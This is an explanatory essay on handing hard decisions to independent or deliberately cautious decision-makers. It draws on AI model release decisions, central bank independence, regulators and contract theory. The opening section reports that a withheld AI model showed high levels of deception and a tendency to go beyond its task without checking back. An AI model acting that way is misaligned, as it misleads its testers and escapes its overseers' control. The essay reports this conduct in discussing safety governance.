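# Delegating judgment to independent or safety-biased decision-makers instead of fixed rules

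## Why choose a decision-maker instead of writing a rule

Delegating judgment means settling in advance who will make a decision, but not what they will decide. Governments do this when they let a central bank set interest rates or a regulator approve medicines, and AI companies have begun to do it for decisions about whether a new model is too dangerous to release. The two more familiar ways to prepare for a hard decision are rules and discretion. A rule fixes in advance what to do under stated conditions. Discretion lets whoever is in charge at the time decide freely, based on what they know then. People look for an alternative to discretion when they fear their own future decisions, because they expect to be under pressure or to want something else by then.

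On Monday, 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its tendency to go beyond the original task without checking back. The timing was bad for OpenAI, because its chief executive was to open the annual developer conference the next day, the same day AI executives were to meet President Trump in Washington, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

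Suppose OpenAI's directors had wanted to prepare for that Monday a year earlier. They could have written a rule, such as one against releasing any model that deceives testers more often than its predecessor did. They could have trusted whoever held the relevant job when the day came. Or they could have chosen the decision-maker in advance, with the pressure of a launch in mind.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that OpenAI made a good decision but should not have been the one to make it. The company has a financial interest in having the best model on the market, some users responded to the news by promising to switch to its rival Anthropic, and companies further behind have even more reason to rush. Fazl Barez of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, also welcomed the decision but wanted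 independent oversight of such choices, and both he and Jackson are more worried about the next decision than this one.

### Time inconsistency

The classic account of why decision-makers might want to limit their own future choices comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, since dams and levees are expensive. Once houses stand on the plain, though, protecting them is the better choice. People expect this, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. If people had been sure that no levees would come, they would not have built there, and the government would never have had to leave any houses unprotected.

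Suppose the houses are worth 10 more to their owners than living elsewhere, an unprotected flood would do 50 of damage, and levees would cost taxpayers 30. Once the houses are built, the government will spend 30 to prevent 50 of damage. The owners foresee this and build, gaining 10 at a public cost of 30. If they had expected no levees, they would have lived elsewhere, because the loss of 50 would outweigh the gain of 10. Owners and taxpayers together would then have been 20 better off.

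Economists call this time inconsistency: the plan that is best when made is no longer the one its maker wants to follow when the time comes. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, π₁ and π₂ are the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ are what the public does, X₁ and X₂ are the functions that describe how the public responds, and S is the social result. In the second period the government takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

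∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan, seen from the start, has one more term:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of expected later policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by the value of that behaviour. By the second period, the earlier behaviour has already happened, so the government drops the term. The two conditions agree only if the term is zero, either because nobody looked ahead or because their earlier behaviour made no difference.

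This problem can arise even when the government is competent and well-meaning. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the objective and that policymakers understand the effects of their actions, and they write that the case against discretion is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, reduces the problem to two conditions. Expectations about future policy must affect what people do now, and what they do now must affect others.

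An AI company's promise to withhold a dangerous model fits this pattern, at least in part. If customers, investors and the company's own product teams expect it to give way, they will sign contracts, book the launch and buy computing capacity, which will make withholding the model very expensive by the time the company has to decide. AI companies also face a simpler problem, which Kydland and Prescott deliberately set aside. The person in charge may be short-sighted, or may by then be someone other than the person who made the promise.

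### What rules and discretion each get wrong

Time inconsistency undermines the argument that discretion is always at least as good as a rule. Until 1977, as Fischer (1988) recounts, that argument seemed right, because a policymaker with discretion could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would have prescribed. But people choosing where to live know that a government with discretion could still decide to build levees later, even if it now says it won't, and only a commitment changes what they expect.

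Rules also give some protection against bad officials. Stokey models a government that switches at random between a farsighted type and a myopic type. If the myopic type is likely enough to hold office, a simple rule is worth adopting, because a well-designed rule restrains the myopic government a lot and the farsighted government only a little.

The weakness of rules is the event that nobody foresaw. A rule need not be rigid, to be fair to it. St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same course in all circumstances ("no flood relief, period") from rules that prescribe different responses to different circumstances. Kydland and Prescott deal with uncertainty in the second way, by making policy depend on whatever the government can observe. That works for the circumstances somebody thought to list. The economist Milton Friedman proposed that the money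 supply grow by a fixed percentage each year, and the blog Uneasy Money describes what happens when people suddenly want to hold more cash: the central bank, bound by the rule, supplies no more of it, and the whole economy has to adjust to the shortage. One can add a clause about the demand for money, and then wait for the next surprise. (Economists call the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open a residual control right.)

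Even the best-known argument for rules, made by Kydland and Prescott, leaves some room for judgment. They want rules simple enough that any departure is obvious, and they suggest that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years and are hard to change "in all but emergency situations". Somebody still has to judge what counts as an emergency. That requires a decision right, a recognised power to make a particular decision, and their argument does not settle who should hold it.

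Unlike a fixed rule, discretion copes with surprises but commits nobody to anything. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay was to last six weeks, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was ready to extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That may be a sensible way to run a delay, but customers and rivals who want to know what will happen in January have to guess whether Anthropic will be satisfied.

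Reputation can partly replace a rule. If the same decision recurs and the decision-maker is patient enough, fear of losing the public's trust can hold them to the plan. Stokey stresses that this depends on the public being able to see what the decision-maker did. In work by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe that Stokey adapts, a central bank that can commit itself picks whichever instrument controls inflation more tightly, while one that cannot commit prefers the exchange rate, which the public can observe, even if it gives somewhat less control. AI developers are poorly placed to rely on reputation because outsiders see a release or a delay but little of the evidence behind it, which is why Barez asked for a way to determine how OpenAI had reached its decision.

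### Independence, bias and expertise

Delegation means choosing who will decide without fixing the decision in advance. Whether that improves on discretion depends on three easily confused properties of the delegate, the person or body who receives the decision. A delegate is independent if nobody can give them orders or dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. They are biased, in the sense used here, if they want something different from what the appointer wants. They are expert if they know more than the appointer.

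If the government handed the levee decision to a hydrologist who shared its goals, the houses would still go up, because the hydrologist would see even more clearly than a minister that spending 30 on levees saves 50 of damage, and would build them. Expertise doesn't help here because the government in the example already knew enough. When lack of knowledge is the problem, the natural choice is an expert who wants what you want, which political scientists call the ally principle. Gilardi (2007) observes in *Same, But Different* that credibility problems call for breaking that principle.

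The government can therefore appoint someone who dislikes public spending so much that they treat a cost of 30 as if it were 60. Everyone knows this delegate will not build levees to prevent 50 of damage, so nobody settles on the plain. The delegate's bias solves the time inconsistency. Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 model, in which a central banker dislikes inflation more than the government does, rests on the same idea. A delegate who gives extra weight to harm is safety-biased.

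The stern delegate also has an advantage over a flat rule against flood relief. If a freak storm threatens an old town with 200 of damage, the delegate will spend the money to protect it, whereas the rule would leave it to flood. But the delegate's bias leads to bad decisions in middling cases, such as refusing levees that cost 30 and would prevent 50 of damage to the same town. The deterrent is also imperfect, since developers who put up enough houses at once can push the damage past 60 and get levees.

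None of this helps if the minister can dismiss the delegate when the water rises. Independence prevents that, but it doesn't remove the temptation to build the levees, because an independent delegate who shares the government's preferences will still build them. Independence is enough only where the pressure comes from outside, such as from voters before an election or investors before a launch, and the delegate would choose well without that pressure.

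Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1996), in *The Trade Off Between Central Bank Independence and Conservativeness*, modeled a central bank with separate parameters for independence and conservativeness, the banker's extra dislike of inflation, and found a trade-off between them. The levee example suggests why. If a half-independent delegate to whom the cost feels like 60 must average that figure with the government's 30, the result is 45, which is less than 50, so the levees are built. If the cost feels like 80 to a sterner delegate, the average is 55, and the plain is empty again. Sternness makes no difference when the delegate has no independence, because the delegate's view then carries no weight.

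Jackson's complaint about OpenAI concerns independence and bias. The company's expertise is hard to match, since its own staff built the model and ran the tests. An outside body might well be more independent and more cautious, but it would probably know less, at least at first. Barez also worried that AI companies might bend outside evaluation to their own benefit. This is usually called capture, where an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it should be checking.

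### Safety frameworks and threshold determinations

AI developers do write rules of a kind in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangers they test for and how they respond. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Most follow an if-then form. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a level that requires stronger measures, and tests its models against that level. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers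 to publish a framework and comply with it.

Someone still has to decide whether the "if" holds. This threshold determination is a judgment about whether a model has reached a level of capability or risk that calls for stronger measures. Tests inform it but rarely settle it, partly because the thresholds are worded loosely. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, and no test score is equivalent to "meaningful". Developers also lack data. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have records and understand how aircraft fail; AI developers mostly measure capabilities as a stand-in for risk, and how to tell that a model has crossed a threshold remains an open question. A low score may also mean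 only that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, another of the researchers the Science Media Centre quoted, adds that tests of single agents do not always predict how agents behave in groups. Anthropic, for example, judged "with some uncertainty" that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but fell short of replacing the rare experts on whom novel weapons depend.

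Two prominent decisions in 2026 also seem to have gone beyond the written thresholds. Anthropic declined to release an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of its hacking abilities. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on the company's process, this was a separate judgment that the framework did not require. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and overstepping, while the 2025 comparison lists the threats its framework covered as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to the same notes, the evidence on an Anthropic model goes to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the determination, so a good part of what looks like a rule is delegated to a particular person.

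That makes it reasonable to ask the same questions about an AI company as about a central bank or an aircraft regulator: who decides, how their goals compare with those of whoever appointed them, what they know and who told them, and who can remove them if their decision is unwelcome.

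## Central banks and the inflation-averse governor

The levee example left open how stern a delegate should be. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, gives an exact answer for an inflation-averse central bank governor, whom economists call "conservative" in a sense unrelated to party politics. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) still count this governor as part of the conventional case for independent central banks.

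### Why central banks inflate

Firms and workers sign wage contracts for the coming year on the basis of the inflation they expect, πᵉ. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheap in real terms, firms hire more people, and output rises. In the textbook version of the model, which is simpler than Rogoff's original,

y = π − πᵉ + ε,

where y is output measured from its normal level, π is inflation and ε is a shock, such as a jump in the price of oil (a negative ε). The shock averages zero and has variance σ². Firms and workers sign first, then the shock arrives, and only the central bank sees it before acting.

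Society's loss is

π² + λ(y − k)².

Zero inflation would be ideal. Society would like output to be k above its normal level, because something such as income tax keeps employment too low. The weight λ is how much society cares about output relative to inflation.

A bank that shares society's preferences takes πᵉ as given, since the contracts already exist, and picks the π that minimises the loss:

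π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) = 0.

Firms and workers can do the same calculation. Knowing that shocks average zero, they expect πᵉ = λk, and the outcome is

π = λk − λε/(1 + λ) and y = ε/(1 + λ).

The term λk is the inflation bias. Output averages zero, as it would without inflation, so society bears λk of inflation every year for no benefit. A bank that suddenly held inflation at zero while everyone expected λk would cause a recession, so good intentions don't help once expectations have formed.

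The other term in π is useful. When an oil shock cuts output, the bank allows some extra inflation, which offsets part of the loss. An ideal rule would keep this response and drop the bias, leaving π = −λε/(1 + λ), but a bank with discretion can't credibly promise that.

In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* (1986), Rogoff thought it unrealistic to prescribe the central bank's policy by law, partly because a law can't anticipate every event. Economists in 1960, for example, probably had a much poorer idea of how to handle an oil shock than they did 25 years later. And the more cases a law tries to cover, the harder it is for outsiders to check whether the bank is complying.

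### How stern the delegate should be

Suppose society instead appoints a governor who uses the weight λ′ in place of λ, and whom nobody can overrule. (Rogoff took seriously the objection that a government able to overrule its bank has only moved its commitment problem.) The governor's inflation bias is λ′k. Society judges the results by its own weight, λ, and expects a loss of

λk² + λ′²k² + σ²(λ + λ′²)/(1 + λ′)².

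The first term is the cost of output that is lower than society would like, which no monetary policy can cure on average. The second comes from the governor's inflation bias, and the third from shocks. Setting the derivative with respect to λ′ to zero gives the best delegate:

λ′k²(1 + λ′)³ = σ²(λ − λ′).

As λ′ goes from 0 to λ, the left side rises from zero to a positive value and the right side falls from a positive value to zero, so they are equal exactly once in between. The best governor therefore puts some weight on output, but less than society does. Rogoff states the same result in terms of inflation, with the ideal governor placing a "large, but finite" weight on it.

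A governor who puts the same weight on inflation as society does responds to shocks as society would wish. Choosing a governor who puts slightly more weight on it makes those responses almost no worse and lowers average inflation. A governor who cares only about inflation keeps it at zero. Even a slight willingness to respond to an oil shock would do some good in that case, and the small amount of inflation it allowed would do almost no harm.

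The four arrangements compare as follows when λ = k = 1. The first three columns of figures are for an economy with large shocks (σ² = 4), and the last is for one with small shocks (σ² = 0.5).

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Variance of output | Expected loss, large shocks | Expected loss, small shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule that adjusts to every shock | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
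| Best delegate | 0.53 | 1.71 | 3.47 | 1.40 |
| Society's own discretion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.25 |
| Rigid zero-inflation rule | 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.50 |

Suppose an oil shock of ε = −2 hits the economy with large shocks. A central bank that shared society's preferences would let inflation rise to 2 and output fall by 1. The best delegate, whose weight on output is about 0.53, would accept inflation of 1.22 and let output fall by 1.31. Under the rigid rule, inflation would be zero and output would fall by 2. Rogoff expected Congress to complain sincerely that the governor was keeping interest rates too high, since wage contracts would already be set and more inflation would now help. Congress would still reappoint the governor, because next year's wage contracts depend on who will be in charge.

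When shocks are small, the best delegate is much more inflation-averse, with a weight of about 0.22. Responding weakly to small shocks does less harm, while the temptation to inflate is as strong as before. A larger k means a stronger temptation, so it also makes the best delegate more inflation-averse.

The rigid rule goes from worst to nearly best as the shocks shrink. It does better than discretion once σ² drops below (1 + λ)k², which is 2 in this example. The best delegate does better than both whatever the size of the shocks, because discretion and the rigid rule are special cases of delegation, with λ′ = λ and λ′ = 0. But in the calm economy the delegate's advantage over the rule is only 0.10, and having a rule that anyone can check may be worth that much.

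Appointers don't need to get the weight exactly right. With large shocks, any λ′ between 0.4 and 0.7 gives a loss within 0.1 of the best. But below about 0.18, the governor is so averse to inflation that society would do better to keep the decision for itself. This bears on the economist Matthew Canzoneri's objection that the public can never be certain what a central banker's preferences are. Rogoff answered that a government can still choose between different pools of candidates, and can learn something from their careers, past statements and whether their friends are bankers.

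### Contracts and targets as alternatives

A conservative governor lowers inflation but causes larger swings in output. Two proposals from the 1990s lower inflation without the larger swings, at least in the basic model, because they don't change how much weight the governor gives to output.

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, ties the governor's rewards to inflation. In the textbook model the right penalty is 2λk for each point. The governor's condition becomes

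π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) + λk = 0,

in which the two λk terms cancel. What remains is the ideal response to shocks, with no bias, and the loss in the economy with large shocks falls from 3.47 under the best conservative delegate to 3.00. The contract works even if the appointer never learns what the shock was, because the penalty depends only on inflation.

Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, offsets the bank's inflation bias by lowering its target. The government sets the target below the inflation rate society wants by λk, the size of the bias, so that inflation averages the rate society wants. If society wants 2 per cent and the bias is 1 point, the official target is 1 per cent and the bank overshoots it by a point on average. Svensson acknowledged that such a target might not be fully credible, but thought it much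 easier to implement than a contract.

New Zealand came closest to using a contract. Its government set the goal in an agreement with the governor and let the bank choose the means. Debelle and Fischer call this instrument independence without goal independence in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994). Walsh noted in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995) that the simple contract is right only for a governor who shares society's preferences, and that others need more complicated incentives. Beetsma and Jensen found in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences* that when the government is unsure of the governor's preferences, a contract does strictly better than an inflation target, and combining the two does better still.

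A conservative governor can still be useful when contracts and targets are available, even though these can curb inflation without harming output. Herrendorf and Lockwood (1997) showed this in *Rogoff's "Conservative" Central Banker Restored*, using a model in which firms and workers get some news of the shock before they agree on wages. If the news is bad, they expect the bank to respond with inflation and build that into wages. Prices then rise with no gain in output. The inflation bias therefore varies with the news, and a fixed penalty or target can remove only its average.

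If we add this to the textbook model and use a contract to correct the average bias, the best λ′ satisfies the same equation as before, with the variance of the foreseen part of the shock replacing k² and the variance of the unforeseen part replacing σ². If firms and workers foresee a quarter of the shock's variance of 4, the ideal loss is 3.50. A fixed contract gives a loss of 4.50, and the same kind of contract with a governor whose weight is about 0.48 gives 3.92.

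A penalty that changed with the news would make a conservative governor unnecessary, as Herrendorf and Lockwood recognise, but someone would have to specify in advance how it should change. Similarly, Svensson found that when unemployment persists from year to year, a fixed target removes only the average bias. The full remedy is a conservative governor with a target that changes with conditions.

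A more recent argument for the conservative governor comes from the years when interest rates were close to zero and central banks had trouble raising inflation. Nakata and Schmidt (2014), in *Conservatism and Liquidity Traps*, found that the mere possibility of rates hitting zero pushes inflation below target in normal times, and that a governor who puts extra weight on stable inflation reduces the shortfall. The same kind of delegate therefore helps when the inflation bias is downward as well as when it is upward.

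### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

Early evidence appeared to strongly support central bank independence. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent. The correlation was close to perfect from 1955 to 1988, according to Kokoszczyński and Mackiewicz-Łyziak (2019), in *Central bank independence and inflation*.

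Independence is hard to measure, though. Researchers usually score a country's central bank law on matters such as who appoints the governor, how long the term is, and whether the bank has to lend to the government. Most indices also award points for a legal duty to put stable prices first, which measures conservativeness rather than independence. Debelle and Fischer remark that this makes the link between measured independence and low inflation almost a tautology, and that it isn't quite one only because banks don't always do what the law tells them. Scores for the same bank can also differ widely between indices. In 1994 the San Francisco Fed gave the example of the Bank of Japan. One index ranked it below the Bank of Italy because Japanese law put it under the Ministry of Finance, while Alesina and Summers placed it slightly above average.

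In the 1990s, the economist Adam Posen raised a more fundamental objection, that independence doesn't cause low inflation. He argued that some countries have powerful groups that oppose inflation, above all in the financial sector, and that these groups lobby for an independent central bank and support it when it raises interest rates. On this view, a country that copied the law but lacked such groups would gain little. Debelle and Fischer raised a similar possibility, that a national aversion to inflation explains both the law and the low inflation. A comparison of sixteen countries can't rule this out.

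In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, Klomp and de Haan (2010) ran a meta-regression, a statistical analysis that treats each study's result as a data point, on 59 studies. They found significant publication bias, meaning that the published results are a skewed sample of what researchers find, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation after allowing for that bias. The choice of independence index did not explain why the studies differed. However, pooling the studies does not answer Posen's objection if they share the same flaw.

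Studies that follow each country through its reforms give better evidence, because a country's permanent traits, such as a settled dislike of inflation, can't explain changes in its inflation rate. In Kokoszczyński and Mackiewicz-Łyziak's data on 51 countries from 1992 to 2012, central bank independence was associated with lower inflation in the 27 emerging and developing economies but had no significant effect in the 24 advanced ones.

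*Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) has the largest sample, covering 134 countries with a 0-to-1 index of central bank independence based on laws from 1972 to 2023. Its estimates allow for each country's past inflation and for the slow build-up of a reform's effects. A move from 0.25 to 0.75 on the index is estimated to eventually lower annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.2 in developing ones. Inflation also had further to fall in developing countries, where it averaged about 25 per cent a year, against 5 per cent in advanced economies. Most of the effect takes around ten years to arrive, so studies that look only at the short run will miss much of it.

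This answers Posen only in part. Suppose voters tire of inflation and elect a government that reforms the central bank and balances its budget. The reform will then appear to have caused a fall in inflation that was due to the voters' change of mood. Athanasopoulos and colleagues try to address this by predicting reforms from the bank's past independence, the laws of neighbouring countries and participation in an IMF programme. But IMF programmes usually come with other measures against inflation, and past independence may reflect the influence of the same lobby that Posen had in mind.

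Research on how reforms work adds some support. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025), in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, studied 155 countries over the same half-century and found that larger reforms slow the growth of money relative to output, again with the full effect after about ten years. The estimated gain in credibility, meaning how close inflation stays to the official target, is modest. A post on the European Central Bank's blog put it at 6 per cent a decade after an average reform, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026).

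Jung and colleagues found the strongest effects in democracies, which seems slightly at odds with the larger gains in developing countries. A model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which they discuss, may reconcile the two. It implies that a new central bank law should matter most where political leaders face moderate constraints. Leaders who face almost none can evade the law, and where strong institutions already constrain them, policy was probably sound before the law passed.

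### The missing cost in output

Rogoff's model also implies that, if countries face similar shocks, those with more conservative central banks should have steadier inflation but less steady output. Alesina and Summers found little evidence that central bank independence affected the level or variability of growth or unemployment. Some economists began to call independence a "free lunch". Debelle and Fischer compared industrial countries from 1960 to 1992 and found that those with steadier inflation also had steadier growth, although the pattern was not statistically significant without Greece.

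Parkin, in *The Effects of Central Bank Independence and Inflation Targeting On Macroeconomic Performance*, examined 26 advanced economies from 1980 to 2011 and again found that independence lowered inflation with no effect on real GDP or unemployment. Inflation targets lowered inflation and also made output steadier, which favours Svensson's solution over Rogoff's, at least in rich countries.

Independent central banks could make output more variable, but other differences between countries could hide the effect. Countries with independent central banks probably also have more disciplined governments, which cause fewer shocks, and Debelle and Fischer suspected that independent central banks were better run. Levine and Mandilaras (2006) extended Rogoff's model to include trade between countries and governments that manipulate the economy around elections. In their model, the increase in output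 variance reappears when every country has an independent central bank and economies become more integrated.

Debelle and Fischer found that output losses in recessions were larger on average in countries with more independent central banks. They also calculated how much output countries lost for each percentage point they cut from inflation. In the early 1980s, Germany, whose Bundesbank was famous for its independence, lost 3.56 per cent of a year's GDP per point, while the United States lost 1.83 per cent. If the Bundesbank's reputation had made it possible to reduce inflation with less lost output, Germany's figure should have been lower than that of the United States.

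*The Economic Consequences of Banking Crises* (Hansen, 2022) provides stronger evidence, from up to 142 countries between 1970 and 2012. In countries with highly independent central banks, banking crises led to larger rises in unemployment and larger falls in credit and share prices. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, the very independent European Central Bank raised interest rates after the American Federal Reserve had begun cutting its own, and started cutting only after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

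These crises differ somewhat from the shocks in Rogoff's model. An oil shock pushes prices up and output down, so the bank has to choose between stabilizing prices and stabilizing output. A banking crisis usually pushes both down, and even a governor who cared only about inflation should respond by cutting rates. Hansen's explanation is that central bankers protect their reputation as inflation fighters and react too slowly to anything else. If that's right, the model understates the harm of appointing an inflation-averse governor, who may keep guarding against inflation during a different kind of crisis.

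Hansen also found that, among central banks free from political interference, those without a legal duty to put inflation first came through banking crises with less damage, and their countries had no more inflation in general. Hansen argues that modern central bankers learn to dislike inflation from their profession, whatever their mandate, so these banks may have had conservative governors all along. The finding therefore doesn't show that independence is enough without a bias against inflation. Few of the studies separate the governor's preferences from the governor's independence, so they support independent central banks better than they support Rogoff's particular reason for having them.

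### Regulators with a biased mandate

Besanko and Spulber (1992), in *Delegation, Commitment, and the Regulatory Mandate*, extended the idea to regulators. Regulators often make threats they would not carry out, and a biased mandate can make those threats credible.

A hypothetical factory owner can save 5 by leaving out a filter, but the resulting pollution would cause 12 in damage. If the regulator later sues, it can force the owner to fit the filter at a cost of 9, but by then only 6 of the damage is preventable, and the case costs the public 8. A regulator who weighs these fairly will not sue, and the owner, knowing that, leaves out the filter. If the legislature requires the regulator to count pollution damage twice, the 6 becomes 12 and the regulator will sue, so the owner chooses to spend 5 now rather than 9 later. The public avoids the 12 in damage, and no case goes to court.

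The regulator's bias does less harm than the central banker's. Shocks arrive every year, and a conservative governor responds too weakly to them, while a regulator with a credible threat to sue seldom has to carry it out. The regulator's bias still does harm when firms break the rules by accident or because they misjudge the regulator. The regulator then sues, even though the suit leaves the public worse off.

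Incentives, like bias, can also make such a threat credible. Tax offices have the same problem, since auditing people who were probably honest looks like a waste of money once they have filed their returns. Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment* considers a government that can commit to overall totals for its audits but not to how it divides them up, because the public can't verify the details. The government can do as well as it would with full commitment by handing the audits to a manager with a simple incentive scheme based on those totals. It does worse if it promises the same totals but runs the audits itself.

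The bias can also favour the firm. A company that finds a cheaper way to run its water pipes or power lines shows the regulator that it can manage on less, and the regulator may then cut the price it is allowed to charge. The company expects this and doesn't look for savings, which economists call the ratchet effect. The government would like to promise to leave the company some of its gains, but once the savings exist it wants lower prices for consumers. *Delegation and the Ratchet Effect* (Currie, Levine and Rickman, 1999) therefore asks whether governments should choose regulators who favour industry. In a related model, *Price Regulation, Investment and the Commitment Problem* (Levine and Rickman) finds that a suitably chosen regulator makes the promise of future profit believable and so improves investment. The choice need not be precise, because regulators with a wide range of preferences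 produced the gain in the paper's simulations.

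## Venture capital contracts and control that shifts with events

Rogoff's conservative governor is in charge every year, including years when a dislike of inflation does harm. Investors and lenders often prefer that the cautious party take over only when things go badly. Economists call this contingent control, meaning that a decision right passes to someone else when a stated event occurs. Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young, risky companies, write it into their contracts with founders, and banks write a version of it into most of their loans to companies.

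### Contracts with gaps

Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, imagines a contract between IBM and Microsoft in 1980. Ideally it would have specified what to do if the internet took off or Microsoft came to dominate operating systems, but nobody could have written those clauses. A contract that leaves out some future events is incomplete, but the two sides can still agree in advance on how they will decide what to do when one occurs. For example, shares usually carry the right to vote for the board, and debt carries the right to seize assets if the borrower doesn't pay.

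Other events are easy to describe but impossible to prove. A founder and an investor may both know that the founder has stopped trying, but neither could prove it to a judge. Economists call such facts observable but not verifiable, and a contract clause that depends on them is hard to enforce.

The theory of who should decide in these cases starts with *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986). In its simplest example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, and later learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so the decision belongs to whoever owns the printing press. Grossman and Hart call this kind of authority a residual control right, and they define ownership as holding such rights.

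Their model has two dates. At the first, two firms agree on who will own which assets, and each manager then makes an investment, a₁ or a₂, that pays off mainly in dealings with the other firm. At the second, circumstances become clear and somebody has to choose q₁ and q₂, the uses of the two firms' assets. Manager i ends up with a benefit of

Bᵢ[aᵢ, φᵢ(q₁, q₂)],

where φᵢ measures how well the two decisions suit manager i. The first contract can't fix the investments, the decisions or the benefits. All it can settle is who owns what.

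Once circumstances are clear, the managers in the model can bargain at no cost and with the same information, so they reach the efficient decision whoever owns the press. But a printer who owns the press can refuse the second run and so demand a larger share of the profit. A publisher who expects this has less reason to spend money on making the book a success. Ownership should go to the manager whose investment gains more from it, though the other manager's investment will suffer. The owner can't avoid this by promising to interfere only when it is useful, because residual rights are the ones that nobody could list in advance.

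In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) define ownership solely as the power to keep others from using an asset. In their example, the chef on a luxury yacht can learn a cuisine at a personal cost of 100, and it is worth 240 to a tycoon, the only customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to strike a deal with both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of the gain, 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can ignore the skipper, who is easy to replace. He then expects half the gain, 120, which exceeds his cost, so he learns it.

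Ownership by the chef would work equally well if only the chef had something to learn. But suppose the skipper can add another 240 by studying the local islands, at a cost of 100. A skipper who has to bargain with both the chef and the tycoon won't do it, so only the tycoon's ownership gets both the chef and the skipper to invest. Their efforts are worthless without the tycoon, even though the tycoon invests nothing.

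Hart and Moore also ask whether the chef might own the galley and the skipper the hull. Each would then be a veto player, because the yacht could not sail without their agreement. If the tycoon also has an investment to make, the tycoon's share of the return drops from a half to a third, and nobody else gains an incentive that makes up for it. As in the flood plain example, people act now according to who they expect to decide later.

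### Is it really impossible to write the contract?

These models assume that people can predict their payoffs but can't describe in advance the events that produce them. The chef can't describe next year's menus well enough to put them in a contract, yet knows exactly how much learning to cook them will pay under each form of ownership. Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that people who can calculate this don't need to describe the future.

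A buyer and a seller who can't describe a future job in advance can still write a contract in terms of payoffs. They might foresee a job that is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60, without knowing what it will be. Their contract can state what each should receive in that case and include a procedure for naming the job later, such as "carry out the job that the buyer proposes". The difficulty is getting both sides to report their values and costs truthfully, but economists know how to design procedures that reward truthful reports.

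According to Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem, parties are no worse off for being unable to describe future events in their contract, under two conditions. They must be able to commit not to renegotiate, and the best contract must treat two events alike if they differ only in ways that affect nobody's preferences. Most models of incomplete contracts met the second condition. In the usual models, the result holds even if the parties can renegotiate, as long as they are slightly risk-averse.

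Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the idea a rigorous basis. Maskin and Tirole count it among the special cases in which even a fully rational contract reduces to something very simple, sometimes to no contract at all. *Unforeseen Contingencies* disputes the claim that parties who can foresee their payoffs can also write the contract. In its model, two parties who share a risk can calculate their expected payoffs, but the right way to share the risk depends on so many fine details that no description they could write comes close. Maskin later noted in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that indescribability can matter when the theorem's conditions fail.

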